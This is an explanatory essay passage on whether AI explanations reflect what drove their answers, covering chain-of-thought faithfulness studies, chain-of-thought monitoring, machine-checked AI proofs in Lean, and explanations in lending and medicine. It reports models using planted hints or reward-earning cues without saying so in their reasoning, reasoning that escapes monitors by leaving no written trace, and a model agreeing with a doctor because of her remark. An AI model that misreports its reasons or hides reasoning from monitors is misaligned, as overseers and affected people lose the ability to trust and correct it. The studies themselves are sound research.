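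Goodfire acknowledges what it calls an "interpretability-to-biology gap". The analysis shows what drives the network's predictions, but not whether the disease changes the length of the fragments or length goes along with something else, such as how the samples were collected. The asthma rule had the same weakness, since it was true of the records for a reason the records did not contain. To settle whether the disease changes fragment length, researchers will need larger and more varied groups of patients, and laboratory experiments on how the fragments form. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

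## Language models that give reasons and proofs for their answers

Researchers had to examine the Alzheimer's network's inner workings to find out what it relied on, but anyone can ask a language model "why?" and get a reply in the terms of medicine or lending. The reply often looks like a good answer to the justification question, but it may not answer the process question at all. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 by saying that it carried the 1. This is a sound reason why the answer is 95, but the model didn't produce the answer that way.

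Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, is not necessarily a trace, though it can look like one. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 16 of 42 sampled papers on medical AI treated chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another version, the user suggested an answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks, so the cues affected their answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the cue.

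One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. When the examples did not favour option A, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered that the sentence was plausible. When the examples favoured option A, "implausible", the model explained that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. A reader who saw only the second explanation might suspect that the model lacked information about football, but would have no reason to suspect that the order of the answers had influenced it.

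In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran an earlier kind of test on newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

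The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where following a planted hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints almost every time but usually mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Measurements on newer models

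Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. He asked 498 questions with five kinds of written hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and in a sixth version that only reordered the options. In 10,276 cases, a written hint moved the model to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
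|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A formatting tag contains the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |
| All five together | 69.7% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and bigger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic reported for it. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement.

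The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. A second method, which accepted any telltale phrase such as "the professor believes" and then passed unclear cases to other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor as disclosure, but a model can mention the professor, write that it will solve the problem independently, and then produce reasoning that reaches the professor's answer.

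Young also searched separately for keywords in the chain of thought and in the final answer, which is all that many users read. The hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets this difference as systematic suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A patient or loan applicant who sees only the answer may not learn about the hint.

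Such tests are informative only when the model follows the planted clue. Claude Opus 4 did so much less often than earlier Claude models, which is an improvement but leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Researchers can also look for contradictions, which requires no planted clues. If a model argues in one conversation that river A is longer than river B, and in another that B is longer than A, at least one of those arguments can't be what determined its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such contradictions on ordinary questions, though fewer in models trained to reason at length.

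### When an explanation leaves out the main thing

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network spreads its calculation over so many units that no paragraph of English can include everything. On three fairly small models, the usual test labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The text had evidently contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

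The researchers also generated many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the others. For hints hidden in formatting or marked with black squares, generating more explanations hardly helped.

The 90% is less reassuring than it looks because researchers can draw 16 explanations, while an applicant normally receives one. If a single explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

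Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Suppose a model reads a loan application, and the applicant's postcode leads it to write about her debts and not her savings. Every sentence about the debts contributes to the refusal, so what the explanation includes is faithful, but it leaves out the postcode. She can't contest the factor that decided her case, which makes the explanation about as bad for her as a false one.

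METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that the chain of thought be regarded as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks needing memory or planning, rather than as a story about its reasons. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps should be on it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test of this idea. When a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using one. A model can adopt a clue such as a professor's opinion without writing anything down, because it requires no working out.

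### Reasoning that models don't need to write down

How much METR's finding guarantees depends on how much a model can do without the scratchpad, and that is growing. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

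where p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower this number in the first and largest stage of training. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and that some changes in network design have the same effect. They call the ability to do without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for how much people can learn from the text, but they expect the text to become less informative as models improve.

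draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* transformer, which runs its calculation through the same layers several times and so can do more between one written word and the next. In September 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes, safety researchers said that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

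Written reasoning may therefore become like the reply about carrying the 1. It may be correct and well expressed, but a model that didn't need the reasoning could have reached the answer some other way.

### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own decisions. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position had affected it, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

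This closely resembles the test in which the right answer was always option A, and the parallel extends to the psychologists' theory of where the explanations come from. They thought people consult shared ideas about why someone would choose stockings, such as the quality of the knit, and report the most plausible one, as an onlooker could.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many demands for transparency apply a double standard. Like Górski, they point out that nobody asks what happened in a judge's brain, and they think people should accept the kind of reasons from a machine that they accept from a judge. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations do call for a higher standard for algorithms, and give self-driving cars as an example. After a crash, a respectable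 reason for swerving wouldn't help engineers find the fault in the system, and they have to find it because every car with the same software shares it.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that the reasons people give are a poor example of faithfulness, but a lender can test a language model more directly than researchers can test a person. Nisbett and Wilson could show that an item's position influenced their shoppers as a group, but not whether it had decided any particular shopper's choice, because nobody can send a shopper back to choose for the first time again. A lender can run the same application with and without the postcode, as often as it likes. When one model decides for everybody and the test costs a few cents, it seems reasonable to expect more of the model than of a loan officer.

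### Reasons that can stand without their author

Sometimes it doesn't matter where a reason came from. A chess player can check a forced checkmate on the board without caring how the engine found it. Mathematical proofs are the best example, because a computer can check every step.

*Lean* is a traditional program that does this. People wrote its rules, and it accepts a proof only if each step follows from them. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

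```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The rest is the proof, which takes the assumption, `h`, and puts its second half before the first. Lean would reject the proof if `h.1` and `h.2` were the other way round, because p would appear where the statement requires q. Another command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for extra assumptions.

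In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, written by their models within hours of each other, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It is known as VP ≠ VNP and concerns two numbers one can calculate from a square table. To get either, pick one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply the entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. The *determinant* gives half of the products a minus sign, and the *permanent* doesn't. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses a table whose rows are 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. One of its six products is 1·5·9 = 45, and together they give:

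```
determinant   45 + 84 + 96 − 48 − 72 − 105 =   0
permanent     45 + 84 + 96 + 48 + 72 + 105 = 450
```

A table with 20 rows already has about 2.4 quintillion products. For the determinant there are shortcuts, so the number of steps grows only like a fixed power of the number of rows, n. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if each step is an addition or a multiplication. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least roughly

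exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. It grows slowly, though. If c were 1, it would be 1.9 for a thousand rows and 2.4 for a million. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a slightly weaker result. The best method anyone knows takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the truth may lie far above both.

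Both proofs have a Lean version. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the length of Anthropic's as 73,000 lines and of OpenAI's as 440,000. As with any large network, nobody has explained how the models' weights produced these lines. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need that explanation, because the justification is complete without it. Lean would accept the same file from a student, and would have rejected it if the model had made a mistake.

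Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem that the paper announces, as 凤凰网 points out. Someone still has to read a small part of the file to check that the definitions of "permanent" and "number of steps" are the usual ones. They should also look for exceptions. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate, and a statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would be false. Readers can also mistake the theorem for the more famous P ≠ NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) warns that the theorem doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate the digits of a number in ways that additions and multiplications can't.

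### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about whether to trust a computer's part in a proof long before neural networks could write proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a traditional program to check cases when they proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ.

The proof assumes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. If this map contained a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country away would leave a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The country could then be put back and given a colour that its neighbours don't use, since they use at most three, so the map wouldn't need five. A piece of map that allows an argument like this is *reducible*. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand pieces, showed that every map must contain at least one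 of them, and used the program to verify that each was reducible. This took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it through and see that it works. He imagined Martians who revere a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was similar, except that we have evidence that computers are reliable. But that evidence comes from experience, and people had not thought a proof needed evidence of that kind.

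He was right that something had changed. The program had a complete trace, but the trace was no use to a reader who couldn't get through it, and a programming error could have made the program report a false case as true. But checking a proof by reading it is not so reliable either. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the same theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

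In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Readers no longer had to trust a program written specially for this problem. They still have to trust the checker, but thousands of unrelated proofs have tested it, and other people can write a second checker and compare the results. Similarly, when a language model states a theorem, readers have to trust the model unless it also gives a proof they can check, such as one written in Lean.

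Checked proofs have since become far longer than Appel and Haken's. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models that November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading eight hours a day, at five seconds a line, would need more than eight years to finish it.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without understanding it

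A certificate from Lean gives a reason to believe a theorem but may not explain why it holds. Hempel's distinction between a reason for believing and an explanation applies to mathematics too, although a mathematical explanation can't be a cause. Someone puzzled by Valiant's conjecture wants to know why a few minus signs make one sum easy and the other hard. The answer may be somewhere in 73,000 verified lines, but a person still has to find it.

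In the post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a proof of the unique games conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released in October. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years. The proof had a Lean certificate, but almost nobody understood it. She told him that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with irrelevant citations and a bizarre new construction. She had to ask an AI model what one part of the proof claimed, and the model pieced the claim together from all over the paper.

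AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it, so understanding becomes a separate job. In his post on VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson also mentions a new method by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for problems like finding the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. They write that AI generated all the main ideas. They verified the argument carefully, then worked to simplify and clarify it. A proof checker could verify the argument, but it could not make it clear to people.

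A certificate is enough for a settled yes-or-no question, but understanding why the answer is true also has practical uses. A mathematician who knows why the permanent is hard might guess which other sums are hard, or see where the argument would fail for P ≠ NP. Within a day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson gave a rough outline of them. Both proofs first compress something and then use *diagonalisation*, an old technique that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list. This outline is far from the full proof, but a person can apply this kind of idea to another problem.

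### What a diagnosis or a credit decision lacks

A lender could also use Lean to prove that the small loan program refuses an applicant exactly when debts exceed 40% of income, for every possible debt and income. The proof would be valid even if the 0.40 in the program were a typing error. Similarly, a proof that Robodebt's software divided each total evenly among the fortnights would have been correct but irrelevant, because the law did not allow that calculation to establish a debt.

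Mathematicians agree on their axioms and definitions before they argue, but a lender and a refused applicant have no agreed premises to start from. They may disagree about whether past borrowers are a fair guide to the applicant, and about how much risk justifies a refusal. Similarly, doctors can agree that tetracycline stains growing teeth and still disagree about how much that matters compared with treating an infection. Even if the lender and the applicant accept every premise, "most people like this default" doesn't entail that this applicant will, so a checker can verify only the arithmetic.

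People can check some parts of a decision independently. An applicant can compare the income on file with her payslips. If a language model suggests preeclampsia and gives high blood pressure as a reason, a doctor can measure the pressure again and test for protein in the urine. The results bear on the diagnosis regardless of what led the model to suggest it, so the reason can be useful even if it is unfaithful, much as a chess line can.

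The origin of a reason matters again when someone relies on the model's judgement. Suppose a doctor tells a model she suspects preeclampsia and asks for a second opinion. The model agrees and argues from the symptoms. If it agreed because of her remark, she still has only one opinion, however good the argument is. A mathematician can ignore this problem because he can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

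Stated reasons can also be true but incomplete. A lender's model might be allowed to refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, but also to make exceptions. It might refuse one applicant, citing her ratio of 45%, and approve another with the same ratio, citing his steady job, although hers is just as steady. Each explanation is accurate on its own, but both leave out that the model treats applicants from their two neighbourhoods differently. The lender would have to rerun her application with his address, or compare many decisions, to discover this.
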